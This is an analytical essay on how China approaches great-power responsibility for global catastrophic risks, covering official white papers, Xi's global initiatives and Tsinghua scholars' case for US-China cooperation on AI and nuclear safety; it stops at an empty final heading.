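# China's role in the international governance of global catastrophic risks, as policy and expert debate describe it

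## Catastrophic risk, great powers and China's place

Global catastrophic risks are dangers that could seriously damage human life or civilisation on a world scale. China has a large part in the main ones. It has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, and it emits more carbon dioxide than any other country. The first known outbreaks of SARS and Covid-19 occurred in China, and Chinese companies build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese officials, Chinese scholars and foreign observers disagree about what China owes the rest of the world in managing these dangers, and about how far others can rely on it. Much of the disagreement concerns the old diplomatic idea that the strongest states have duties which weaker states do not.

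### The risks and the bodies that govern them

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. An existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Covid-19, which killed millions, fell far short of the one-tenth threshold, though a worse pandemic might reach it. Other definitions set no number and include the collapse or serious impairment of civilisation. A war that killed one person in twenty and destroyed world trade would count under these broader definitions but not under the one-tenth threshold.

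Nobody can say how likely these catastrophes are. In *China's Perception of Existential Risk*, Gittings (2024) borrows the principle that a very low probability can still mean a very high risk if the outcome is catastrophic. The principle comes from a climate study that Tsinghua University in Beijing helped to produce. Small chances also add up over time. Gittings cites the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of catastrophe at one in six over the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is less than 0.2% a year, low enough that almost any government could leave the problem to its successors.

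Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced AI are the four risks that matter most for China's role. No state can contain any of them alone, because soot from burning cities, viruses, greenhouse gases and copied software all cross borders. Rhodes and Kemp's longer list includes asteroid strikes and super-volcanic eruptions. Governments can cause the four main risks, or make them much worse, so these raise questions of blame and duty that asteroid strikes do not. Gittings names the same four but leaves AI out of his study, because he doubts that it is a threat on the same level unless its misuse sets off a nuclear war. That judgement, from February 2024, is the most contestable in his piece.

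No single body governs these risks. Rhodes and Kemp, whose text dates from 2019, found no central organisation with the power to foresee them or to coordinate a response, and they found that the treaties which do exist often lack means of enforcement. Each risk has its own main forum:

- For nuclear weapons it is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. Washington and Moscow made most of the actual cuts in treaties between themselves.
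- For pandemics it is the World Health Organization, with its International Health Regulations.
- For climate change it is the UN Framework Convention of 1992, under which governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015.
- AI has nothing of comparable standing. In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp found that no international law directly governed the development of machines with roughly human abilities. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue among governments, neither of which can bind anyone.

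Poorer states struggle to take part in so many forums, as Rhodes and Kemp point out. This leaves more of the work, and probably more of the influence, to states with large foreign ministries.

### Great-power responsibility

If no world body can govern catastrophic risks, perhaps the great powers must. Kopra (2019), in *China and Great Power Responsibility for Climate Change*, traces this idea to the Congress of Vienna of 1814–15, where the victors over Napoleon, together with France, claimed a special position in Europe. The small states concluded that the great powers now had special responsibilities for their well-being. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations wrote a version of this bargain into the UN Charter, which gave the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and gave its five permanent members (the P5) a veto. The P5 are also the five states that the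 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

Hedley Bull set out the standard theory of great powers in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), which includes a chapter on *The Great Powers and International Order*. Bull was a leading figure in the English School, a group of scholars who hold that states form a society with common rules even though no government stands above them. He defines a great power as a strong state that other states recognise as having special rights and duties, and whose own leaders and people believe it has them. *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility* (Loke, 2016) finds two tasks in Bull's theory. The great powers manage their relations with one another, and as a group they direct affairs between themselves and everyone else. For Bull, this arrangement is legitimate only if enough other states clearly accept it. The great powers therefore get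 their privileges in exchange for keeping order, and if they fail, other states have grounds to dispute those privileges.

Bull was describing a role that great powers sometimes play, but he did not think they play it reliably. Realists, who explain world politics by power and interest, reach a similar conclusion without relying on the idea of an international society. Kenneth Waltz, the best known of them, agreed that the most capable states take on special tasks, but he thought they do so because they have the most to lose if the system breaks down. That explanation partly works for catastrophic risks, since a great power has reason to avoid a nuclear war even if it cares about nobody else. It explains less well why a government should pay for safety that mostly benefits foreigners or people not yet born.

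The theory of great power management originally focused on war and the balance of power. In *Great power management in international society*, Shunji Cui and Buzan (2016) trace the practice from the eighteenth century to the present, as it expanded from traditional security to "non-traditional" security, which covers non-military threats such as disease and climate change. Kopra goes further and argues that states increasingly have to protect the climate to count as responsible great powers. Within the English School, pluralists would justify this duty by the danger to order among states, and solidarists by the harm to human beings.

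"Responsibility" covers several questions, and governments can agree on one while disagreeing on another. Loke asks who is responsible, to whom, for what and why. Kopra also asks who judges. For catastrophic risks, three questions matter most.

- **Who has the duty?** A state can claim the role of a great power, or others can assign it, and the two need not match. In the Second World War Franklin Roosevelt wanted China to be one of the "Four Policemen" of the coming peace, and China's Nationalist government was glad to accept. Winston Churchill, as Loke recounts, called it "quite untrue" that China was a world power equal to Britain, the United States or Russia. More recently the mismatch has often run the other way: Western governments assign China the duties of a great power, and Beijing answers that it is still a developing country.
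- **How much does it owe?** Kopra uses a distinction from the philosopher David Miller. Outcome responsibility is what an actor bears for its own decisions, and remedial responsibility is the duty to help those in need. The two can give very different answers for the same country, which may have done little to create a danger and yet be able to do a great deal about it.
- **Who judges?** No court rates the conduct of great powers. Smaller states and campaigners can lobby them, Kopra writes, but in the end the great powers write the rules for great powers. Bull's condition of acceptance gives everyone else some leverage and no procedure for using it. This is one reason why governments argue about forums. When Britain brought climate change to the Security Council in 2007, China was among the members that doubted whether the Council was the right place to discuss it.

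### How the idea reached China

China had its own ideas about great-power duty long before foreigners began to tell it what that duty was. At the 1944 Dumbarton Oaks conference, which drafted the plan for the United Nations, the Nationalist delegation proposed a stronger organisation than the other powers wanted, with more emphasis on racial equality, justice and international law. Loke finds that the delegation gave way on much of this, partly to protect China's new standing. The Communists won the civil war in 1949, but the People's Republic did not take over China's UN seat until 1971. Foot's 2018 paper, *Chinese power and the idea of a responsible state in a changing world order*, describes how observers saw Mao's China as a revolutionary challenger to the norms of global order, and Deng Xiaoping's China mostly as a state adapting to them.

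By the late 1990s, discussion of China's role focused on responsibility. President Jiang Zemin told the Russian parliament in 1997 that China and Russia, as major powers and permanent members of the Security Council, had an important responsibility for world peace. *Power and responsibility in Chinese foreign policy* (Zhang and Austin, 2001) is an edited volume on the subject and includes a chapter by Foot.

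The phrase that stuck, though, was "responsible stakeholder", which came from Robert Zoellick, then US deputy secretary of state. He used it on 21 September 2005 in *Whither China*, a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit group. Zoellick (2005) argued that seven American presidents had worked to bring China into the international system and had succeeded, so membership was no longer the issue. China had prospered inside the system and now had a responsibility to strengthen it. All states pursue their interests through diplomacy, he said, but a stakeholder also works to sustain the system on which its prosperity depends. As long as China left others unsure how it would use its power, he argued, the United States and other countries would hedge against it.

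In his speech, Zoellick made a long list of requests that strongly reflected American priorities. He wanted China to crack down on the theft of intellectual property, let markets adjust its exchange rate, stop trying to "lock up" energy supplies, help to end the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes, act on Darfur, settle its differences with Taiwan peacefully and open up its own politics. Catastrophic risk had a small place in the speech. Zoellick named disease and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the problems that the two countries would handle better together, but climate came up only in the name of an energy partnership. He asked China to be open about its military spending, intentions and doctrine, and proposed no limits on its forces. Later debates about nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI took their vocabulary from the speech, but it contains no plan for dealing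 with any of them.

The phrase "responsible stakeholder" caught on quickly all the same. Aaron Friedberg, an American scholar of Asian security, wrote in 2006 that few official speeches change a debate, but that this one had helped to do so in the United States and other countries (*What Does It Take for China to Be a "Responsible Stakeholder"?*). The White House put the phrase into its National Security Strategy the same year.

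The Chinese reception was mixed. Interpreters had trouble finding a word for "stakeholder", according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Robert Zoellick's Responsible Stakeholder Speech*. A commentary in the state-run *China Daily*, reposted by the website China Digital Times, praised the speech as proof that President George W. Bush had rejected confrontation and containment. The government was more careful and, Kopra reports, issued no official remarks on the concept. When President Hu Jintao met Bush in 2006, he adopted "stakeholder", which raised China's status, but left out "responsible", saying that the two countries were not only stakeholders but should also be "constructive partners".

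Other Chinese writers were openly suspicious of talk of "China's responsibility". *China's Rise and "Responsibility" in the 21st Century* (Nordin and Smith, 2020) collects their arguments. Some, including Ma Zhengang, saw such talk as a politer version of the "China threat" argument and a way for the West to restrict what China could do. Yuan Peng, an analyst at a Beijing think tank, said that China "does not base its notion of international responsibility on U.S. expectations". The People's Republic joined the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund only in 1980, decades after other governments had designed them, so a duty to sustain the system could easily look like a duty to serve an order that others had made.

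The suspicion seems fair as a reply to Zoellick. Even Kopra, who takes great-power duties seriously, thinks Zoellick mainly wanted to describe China's responsibilities in the light of American interests. But it is an objection to who judges China and which responsibilities are listed, and it doesn't show that China has no duty. It is weakest on catastrophic risks, since a nuclear war or a severe pandemic would kill Chinese people whoever had written the rules. The usual Chinese alternatives have the same problem. Nordin and Smith observe that scholars who want to replace Western norms with Chinese ones still take responsibility to mean that everyone should comply with supposedly universal rules, which a different elite would write.

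China, like the United States, now tells other countries what responsible states do. Yeophantong (2013), in *Governing the World*, already saw Chinese thinking becoming less averse to taking the lead. In January 2017, days before Donald Trump took office, President Xi Jinping told the World Economic Forum in Davos that every signatory of the Paris Agreement should stick to it, as a responsibility to future generations.

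Mistrust has grown along with this confidence. Gittings found that an online search for "China" and "existential risk" mostly turned up Western politicians and commentators who call China an "existential threat". He argues that the more each side believes this of the other, the less they will cooperate on the dangers that face everyone. There are four competing views on what should follow.

| View | In one sentence |
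|---|---|
| The official Chinese view | China is a responsible major country and also a developing one, and it will do its share through the United Nations, on terms that no rival power dictates. |
| Joint responsibility | The United States and China can do more than anyone else to cause or prevent a catastrophe, so they owe it to the world to manage these risks together. |
| Rivalry first | Neither power can safely rely on the other's promises, so each must look to its own strength first and cooperate only where it can check the results. |
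| Not the great powers alone | The great powers create much of the danger and then judge their own conduct, so other states and international bodies need a real say. |

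## The official Chinese view of a responsible major country

Chinese officials say that everyone shares the world's risks, but that governments fail to control them because strong states try to dominate weak ones and because much of the world is still poor. They argue that China, as a responsible major country, should help to remove both causes, through the United Nations and within the means of a developing country. Since 2019 the government has made this case in three white papers, which are public statements of policy, and in four "global initiatives" that Xi Jinping has announced.

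### The 2019 white paper

The State Council Information Office, which publishes white papers for China's cabinet, issued *China and the World in the New Era* (2019) for the seventieth anniversary of the People's Republic. Much of it responds to foreign fears about China's rise, including by denying that a country that grows strong will always seek "hegemony", the standard Chinese term for domination by the strongest.

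The paper also states that major countries should meet responsibilities "commensurate with their status" and put the future of humanity ahead of the pursuit of dominance. China promised to balance its rights with its obligations and to consider what other countries expected of it. It offered to shoulder "shared responsibilities as major countries" with the United States. Some Chinese writers had dismissed such language as a Western device for restraining China, but the government was now using it itself.

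The duty had limits, though. Officials wrote that China was still the world's largest developing country and that its biggest contribution to world peace was to make itself prosperous and stable. That is less self-serving than it sounds, because the collapse of a country of 1.4 billion people would hurt everyone. But this reasoning also lets a government count almost any domestic success as a contribution to the world.

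Chinese officials gave catastrophic risks little separate attention. They listed weapons of mass destruction, climate change, biohazards and major communicable diseases among the threats to security, and warned that information technology and AI posed "visible threats to human lifestyles and even existence". They wanted all countries to write common rules for new technology, with human safety as the minimum. They said more about politics, naming unilateralism, protectionism, hegemonism and power politics among the main factors affecting world peace. They also accused governments that walked out of treaties of breaking "the spirit of contract". This criticism was probably aimed at the United States, which had announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement.

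### Development, security and civilisation

Xi launched the Global Development Initiative at the UN General Assembly in 2021 and the Global Security Initiative at the Boao Forum for Asia in 2022, as Modern Diplomacy's *Together for Tomorrow* recounts. The Global Civilization Initiative followed in 2023, at a meeting between the Chinese Communist Party and foreign political parties. In a white paper later that year, *A Global Community of Shared Future*, the State Council Information Office said that development supplies the material basis for security, security makes development possible, and respect between civilisations supports both.

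The development initiative aims to speed up work on the UN's 2030 Agenda, a set of goals on issues such as poverty, hunger and health. In the Chinese argument, it is security policy as well as foreign aid policy. Officials wrote in the 2023 paper that "non-development is the biggest threat to security".

The security initiative has the most to do with catastrophic risk. Xi announced it on 21 April 2022, eight weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the government set out its six commitments and twenty priorities for cooperation in *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023). The central idea is that security is indivisible, meaning that no country should make itself safer at the expense of another. This idea fits nuclear weapons quite well. If one country builds defences that might protect it from retaliation, its rival has a reason to build more missiles, and both may end up in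 greater danger.

The priorities cover all four of the main catastrophic risks:

- Major countries have "particularly important responsibilities" for peace, and those with nuclear weapons should talk more in order to reduce the risk of nuclear war.
- Governments should set up an international mechanism on AI with broad participation.
- The World Health Organization should lead the response to epidemics, and laboratories should become safer. Scientists should consult the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model for codes of conduct, "on a voluntary basis".
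- Climate change comes in the last of the twenty priorities, where it shares a sentence with supply chains and the 2030 Agenda.

It would be hard to object to any of this, and a government could endorse nearly all of it without changing what it does.

In the civilisation initiative, Xi calls for respect for the diversity of civilisations, for "common values of humanity" and for more exchanges between peoples. The initiative does not directly address catastrophe, but officials draw on it to argue that no country's political system is the standard for others, and that a Western democracy therefore has no special authority to decide who counts as responsible.

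### The 2023 paper and the survival of civilisation

Officials call the world order they want a "community with a shared future". According to the State Council Information Office, Xi first presented the idea in a 2013 speech in Moscow. He expanded it into a five-point proposal at the United Nations in 2015 and into five goals in Geneva in 2017. The goals were lasting peace, common security, common prosperity, openness between cultures and a clean environment.

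The 2023 white paper, which marked ten years of the idea, opens in surprisingly dark terms. It says the planet faces immense crises, some of them unforeseeable, and that "whether human civilization can survive these has become an existential issue". At least in the English version, this is close to the language used by people who study existential risk. Officials later warn that if the pursuit of power and profit leads to vicious competition or armed conflict, humanity will certainly destroy itself.

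They then sort the world's troubles into four "deficits", in peace, development, security and governance. They put nuclear war under peace, calling it a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity. Biological threats come under security, and climate change, Covid-19 and the lack of sound rules for AI come under governance. They give figures only for the development deficit: more than 100 million additional people in poverty, nearly 800 million hungry, and the first fall in thirty years in the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, health and education.

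For nuclear war, Covid-19 and climate change, the government pairs a slogan with a record and some proposals.

- **Nuclear war.** China wants a "community of shared future on nuclear security". It supports the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, points to its own pledge of no first use, and takes credit for pushing the five recognised nuclear powers towards a joint statement. In that statement, of January 2022, their leaders affirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and that nobody must ever fight one.
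- **Covid-19.** China wants a "community of health for all". Officials say that it sent help to more than 150 countries and international organisations. They also say that it was among the first to promise vaccines as a global public good, to support waiving the patents on them and to start producing them jointly with other developing countries.
- **Climate change.** China wants a "community of life for humanity and nature". It aims to reach its peak of carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and carbon neutrality before 2060. It supports the UN climate treaties on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which means that every state must act but not equally, and it trains officials from poorer countries.

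These proposals are modest compared with the danger described in the opening lines. The climate targets are real commitments with dates. The Covid-19 passage describes what China gave once the disease had spread, but doesn't address how quickly a government should tell others about an outbreak. Officials want the nuclear powers to keep to a joint statement now and eventually to abolish all nuclear weapons, but they describe no steps in between.

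### The Global Governance Initiative

Xi announced the fourth initiative on 1 September 2025 in Tianjin, at an enlarged meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a group of mostly Asian states that includes China, Russia and India. It deals with the institutions through which states should do what the first three initiatives call for. Foreign Minister Wang (2025), in *Deeply Understanding the Major Historical Significance of the Global Governance Initiative*, tied its timing to the eightieth anniversary of the United Nations.

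China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) starts from three faults in existing institutions. Developing countries have too little say, states ignore the UN Charter and Security Council resolutions, and the institutions produce too few results. In response the ministry sets out five principles:

1. Every state, whatever its size or wealth, has an equal right to take part in decisions and to run its own affairs.
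2. International law applies to all states in the same way, and major countries must take the lead in defending it.
3. All states decide global matters together, with the United Nations as the main forum.
4. Global governance exists for the well-being of ordinary people.
5. It should solve real problems, both urgent and long-term.

The ministry wants the present institutions to work better and to give more weight to developing countries. It denies that it wants to overturn the existing order or build a parallel one.

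The concept paper also names six areas where rules are most lacking: international finance, AI, cyberspace, climate change, trade and outer space. It does not mention nuclear weapons or disease, two of the dangers that could kill the most people, even though it is China's main statement on how to reform world governance. A reasonable explanation is that both already have treaties and the security initiative covers them.

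The government filled some of the gaps in *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper dated 17 June by the state news agency Xinhua (2026). The paper repeats the six priorities and also covers China's record on nuclear weapons, climate, AI and health. China now promises to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak by 2035. On AI, China wants humans to keep control of weapon systems at all times, and the paper mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative and China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. On health, China supports the central role of the World Health Organization and claims a leading part in the talks on the Pandemic Agreement.

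In an added passage, officials write that global governance must balance present needs against those of future generations, and that people alive today should not pass on "the problems that we should solve". People who worry about existential risk often make the same point, because human extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. The officials use the point to support fairer and more stable institutions, and do not extend it to extinction.

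### The argument step by step

No single text sets out the whole argument in order, but together they support a fairly tight version of it.

1. **The risks are shared.** Countries are not in some 190 small boats, as officials like to put it, but in one large ship. Even the strongest state can't protect itself alone.
2. **They persist because of domination and poverty.** When strong states seek absolute security, others feel threatened and arm themselves. When they form blocs, impose sanctions or leave treaties, they destroy the trust that cooperation needs. Poor countries, meanwhile, lack the means to deal with shared dangers, and poverty breeds new conflicts.
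3. **The remedy has to remove those causes.** States need a stronger United Nations, in which all of them are equal and which they therefore trust. Poor countries need development, and the strongest countries need to restrain themselves.
4. **China must do more as it grows stronger, but as a developing country.** It sits on the Security Council and can lead by example. It also has many people to lift to a decent standard of living, and it did not design the present order.

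The claim that countries share a common fate is hard to dispute, at least for nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and some uses of AI. There is also a good practical argument for the proposed remedy. In 2026 the State Council Information Office wrote that rules win wide recognition only if all countries have taken part in making them on equal terms. A rule on dangerous research, for example, would do little good if half the world's laboratories were in countries that had no say in it and saw no reason to obey.

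The account of causes is weaker, and most of the argument depends on it. It fits nuclear war best, because rival states do create that danger for one another, but it fits the other risks less well. Poverty makes pandemics worse, because poor countries may detect outbreaks late and struggle to treat the sick, but a new virus can also appear in a rich country or escape from an advanced laboratory. Climate change is mostly a result of development. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide by growing richer, which is why its officials now speak of green development. The most capable AI comes from wealthy companies in the most advanced economies. The government's worry about an "AI divide" between rich and poor countries is a serious concern about fairness, but closing the divide wouldn't make a dangerous system safe.

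Hegemony also can't fully explain failures of cooperation, because states that trust each other still have a reason to let others pay for clean energy or disease monitoring. The 2026 paper mentions this problem once, as the "tragedy of the commons". It treats the problem as a matter of adopting a broader outlook, but a government with a broad outlook can still wait for its neighbours to pay first.

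### Who has the duty, and how much?

Under the doctrine, all states have responsibilities, major countries have more, and developed countries have to pay. In its 2025 concept paper, the foreign ministry asks developed countries for "more resources and public goods" and asks developing countries to work together and do their best.

China appears in two of these groups. It is one of the most powerful countries, but it classes itself as a developing country by wealth. The two descriptions are compatible, since a country can be strong because it is large while its average citizen is still fairly poor. However, outsiders cannot tell in advance which description will apply. China speaks as a major country on peace and war, but on climate finance it reminds developed countries of their obligations.

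Beijing does not always claim the lighter obligations of a developing country. It has announced that it will not seek new special treatment at the World Trade Organization, where developing countries can get easier terms. This suggests that China's developing-country status can change as the country develops.

It is also unclear which other countries are "major". In *China Elaborates on Its Global Security Initiative* (2023), David Shinn, a former American ambassador, quoted the foreign minister's call for better relations among major countries and added in brackets that the minister had not identified them.

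The official view is less clear about how much China should do. In 2019 the State Council Information Office described countries' responsibilities as "commensurate with their status". It then wrote that a country's status depends on its openness of mind, breadth of vision and sense of responsibility, and not on its size, strength or power. This is partly circular, because a country's responsibilities depend on its status and its status depends partly on how responsible it is. The formula therefore can't be used to work out a specific number of warheads or sum of money. In 2023 the office kept the sentence about status but dropped the one about commensurate responsibilities.

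In practice, China's duties are most specific where an outside formula or a public target sets them. The clearest case of a duty that has grown as China has become richer is its share of the regular UN budget, which rose from less than 1% in 2000 to over 20% in 2025 because members pay largely according to national income. China's climate targets have dates and percentages, though Beijing chose them itself. On nuclear weapons and AI, the white papers contain principles but no quantities.

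### Who judges?

Chinese officials state clearly that no single country or small group of countries may decide other countries' responsibilities, and that nobody may replace the UN Charter with a "rules-based order" of its own making. This is the Chinese doctrine's most direct response to Zoellick's list.

The official documents are less clear about who should examine a major country's conduct. According to the 2025 concept paper, "global affairs should be decided by all", but states together have no regular way to examine the conduct of one of them. The Security Council can't do this for its permanent members, because they can veto its resolutions. The Chinese government complains in its 2026 white paper that "a certain major power" has blocked Council resolutions. It wants more seats for developing countries, especially African ones, but does not propose to limit the veto, which China also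 holds.

China's other proposals show the same preference for consent. In 2025 it helped found the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, and 33 states signed the convention. A mediator helps governments reach a settlement but, unlike a court, cannot impose one. Consent has advantages in a border dispute, but it is less useful when a government suspects that another country's laboratory is unsafe, because the principle of non-interference allows that country to say that its laboratories are its own affair. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* partly addresses this problem through its principle of indivisible security, which ties every state's right to security to obligations towards others, but it gives nobody the power to inspect.

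With no outside judge, Chinese officials largely assess their country's record themselves, and they do so generously. The 2026 paper describes China as the major country "with the best peace and security record". The 2019 paper claims that China had not provoked a single war or conflict in seventy years, but Chinese troops invaded Vietnam in 1979.

Beijing also says that nearly 160 countries and international organisations support the Global Governance Initiative and that more than 60 countries have joined a group of friends to promote it. These numbers matter by Bull's test of acceptance, but they are weak evidence of trust. A government can welcome a call for a stronger United Nations without believing that China will behave well in a crisis. China Policy's *first reactions to Xi's Global Security Initiative* reports a 2023 survey in which 44.5% of Southeast Asian respondents had little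 or no confidence that the security initiative would benefit their region, and 27.4% were confident that it would.

### Clear causes and vague duties

The main objection to the doctrine is that officials describe the causes of global risk much more precisely than anyone's duty to reduce it, and that most of the causes they name are US actions. The 2026 paper says that "a certain major power" has left international organisations and agreements, cut off funds to key bodies and paralysed dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization. It says that other unnamed countries have formed blocs, started trade wars and imposed illegal sanctions. The paper lists proliferation and "nuclear sharing", the arrangement by which the United States keeps nuclear weapons on the territory of some allies, as nuclear dangers, but not the growth of China's own arsenal. It describes China's duties less precisely,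 using the verbs champion, uphold, promote and lead.

Foreign analysts have made related complaints. Shinn called the security initiative "nebulous". China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, found that the initiative was still broad and vague two years after its launch, "most likely by design". Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Latest Global Leadership Bid* argues that the talk of improving existing institutions hides a more fundamental strategic aim. That may well be true, but a government can have selfish reasons for a good proposal, as the United States did when it supported the United Nations in 1945. The vagueness is the more serious problem, since other countries can't rely on a promise if they don't know what it covers.

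The Chinese texts contain the material for three replies.

The most obvious explanation is that the detail has to come later. If all countries are to decide together, China can't hand them a finished list of duties without doing what it accuses Washington of doing. The foreign ministry says it wants to build consensus first and then "identify deliverables". This is fair, and most treaties do begin with general principles, but it explains only why China doesn't specify other countries' duties. A government can consult others and still state its own duties exactly, as China did when it set dates for its carbon emissions targets.

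Officials also cite China's actions, including more than 50,000 peacekeepers sent abroad, a standby force of 8,000, medical teams in 77 countries and regions and, by 2026, more than US$23 billion mobilised for development. This record is substantial and deserves more attention than foreign critics usually give it. Most of it, however, concerns ordinary war, illness and poverty. Such work helps people whether or not a catastrophe ever comes, but it doesn't show what China would do to prevent one.

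The best reply is that restraint is itself a duty, and a fairly precise one. Chinese officials who condemn states for leaving treaties, withholding their dues, forming blocs or threatening the weak are also describing what a responsible major country must not do. Anyone can check whether a government has paid its UN contributions or stayed in the Paris Agreement. Restraint by the strongest states may do more to prevent nuclear war than any new programme. But these prohibitions cover much less where no rule exists yet. A state could stay in every treaty, pay its dues and threaten nobody, and still be slow to report a new virus or allow a company to release a dangerous AI system.

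## The case for joint responsibility with the United States

Some Chinese scholars, and foreign advocates of engagement with China, focus more narrowly than the white papers do on what happens to a global danger if Beijing and Washington do not both act on it. They think that for some dangers, above all those from advanced AI, action by the other 190 or so countries will not be enough. They conclude that the two powers owe the world a minimum of cooperation, even while they compete and before they trust each other.

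Three scholars who make this case in English all work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian belong to its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and Xue Lan, a specialist in science policy, heads its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). They are too small a group to represent Chinese opinion in general, but they have long experience of talking to Americans. Since October 2019, CISS has held 14 rounds of discussions on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. These are Track 2 talks, in which the participants are experts without official authority.

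### Sun Chenghao's argument

Sun makes the fullest Chinese case for joint responsibility in *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, a short essay published in May 2026, just before President Trump was due to visit Beijing. Sun concedes that the Trump administration treats global governance in a largely unilateral or transactional way. He thinks this account is incomplete, because rivalry has not removed the conditions that make cooperation necessary.

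Sun's argument begins with the fact that climate change, pandemics, food shortages and new technologies increasingly affect one another. A war that cuts off fuel and fertiliser, for instance, can leave a poor country with less food and less money for its hospitals just as an epidemic arrives. These connections are a reason to cooperate, as Sun argues, but they also help disputes spread, so that a disagreement over computer chips can easily disrupt a meeting about disease.

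Sun also says that no single country can manage these problems, and that many global efforts will fail unless both China and the United States take part. He doesn't say that the two would be enough. His claim is strongest for AI, where both countries work at the technical frontier. Managing the risk from nuclear weapons also requires Russia, and in the first weeks of a pandemic the country that matters most is the one where the outbreak starts, which may be neither China nor the United States.

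Sun adds that many states, including poorer ones that refuse to side with either power, still expect both to supply stability and public goods, such as disease monitoring, that benefit everyone whether or not they paid for them. The argument needs this claim because being able to help does not by itself create a duty to help. The claim is close to Bull's idea that great powers hold their position in exchange for keeping order. But Sun names no states and cites no surveys, and a government that wants help from both powers may still not want them to set the agenda together.

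Sun also thinks that Beijing and Washington disagree less than they seem to. American officials occasionally talk of a "G2", a partnership between the two countries, and Sun interprets this as a recognition of shared responsibility. China rejects any scheme that implies spheres of influence, but it says that major powers should act "commensurate with their capabilities". In his view, both sides accept the need to cooperate but still disagree about how to frame it.

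When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The two remarks are compatible if Trump wants precautions between the two countries but no worldwide rules. Chinese officials want all states to make rules together through the United Nations, so the two governments disagree in substance over who should make the rules and whether they should bind anyone.

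Sun concludes that the two countries should cooperate task by task, each doing its own part alongside the other, without shared values or a return to the closer relations of earlier decades. He would begin with the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons. AI speeds up military decisions, makes commanders rely more on automated systems and creates new ways to misread an opponent. Both governments have already affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun wants them to take that principle to the other nuclear states and work out common rules on human control and the risk of escalation. In practice, the two would then be setting the agenda jointly, without having to call it a G2. He expects each to see an advantage in this, since China presents major powers as leaders in global governance and the Trump administration presents itself as a force for peace.

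The pledge is a sensible place to start, because no government wants a machine to begin a nuclear war without its leaders' consent. But it covers much less than the dangers Sun lists. A president could keep the final decision and still have only a few minutes to judge a warning from an automated system, with no time to check it. Rules against that would have to deal with early-warning and command systems, which armed forces keep secret, so they will be much harder to agree on than the pledge was.

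### Cooperation without trust

Sun says little about how two governments that expect the worst of each other could do any of this. Xiao (2026) addresses this problem directly in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writing that China and the United States may never be partners in AI, but that they share a responsibility not to become "joint contributors" to systemic or even existential risk. This is a smaller duty than Sun's, because the two countries could meet it without producing any public goods, as long as they did not together make a catastrophe more likely.

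In Xiao's account, American officials treat Chinese AI as a challenge to their whole system, and many people in China suspect that American safety rules are a means of containment. Both sides understand the risks fairly well, but cooperation stalls because each government first asks whether a proposal would help the other. AI makes this worse because outsiders can hardly tell what a complex, fast-changing system is for or how its owners intend to use it.

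She adds a cultural explanation. In the Western tradition of security policy, governments build trust gradually through rules and openness. In China's diplomatic culture, she writes, trust is more often a precondition of cooperation, so a formal arrangement with a distrusted rival in a sensitive field looks riskier than no arrangement. If she is right, American negotiators who offer inspections to build trust may find that their Chinese counterparts want trust first. Such generalisations are hard to test, and governments of all kinds have refused inspections simply because they had something to hide.

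Xiao calls it unrealistic to expect "strategic mutual trust" in AI and proposes limited technical cooperation that can work without it. The two sides could tell each other about AI failures and accidents, agree on basic safety principles for high-risk uses, discuss how people misuse models, keep crisis channels open, and issue warnings through international bodies. The aim would be to make miscalculation less likely. She borrows the term "security dilemma" from the political theorist John Herz, who argued that states that stop cooperating out of fear often leave everyone less safe.

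*AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (May 2026), by Xiao, explains more concretely what a miscalculation might look like. AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in software and to attack them automatically. If a fault caused an automated system in one country to damage a power grid in the other, the victims might be unable to tell the fault from an attack, and if tensions were already high they might respond as if it were one. A prompt and believable explanation could prevent that, but only if the two governments already have a way to deliver it. Her other example is biology, where AI might give small groups abilities that once required a state laboratory. Neither government gains from that, so both have a reason to share information. She also suggests joint discussions of how to test models for safety.

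Xiao supports cooperation, but in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026) she asks how to stop talk of security from becoming a tool of exclusion. She discusses distillation, a technique for training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. American companies and policymakers had begun to describe it as a security threat when Chinese firms used it, although she says American firms had used similar methods among themselves. Earlier Chinese writers had the same suspicion of "responsibility", and it has some basis, since a safety standard can double as a trade barrier. But security and exclusion can also be impossible to separate. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, any sensible precaution would keep some people away from it, and those people would have grounds to call it exclusion.

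### Xue Lan before two audiences

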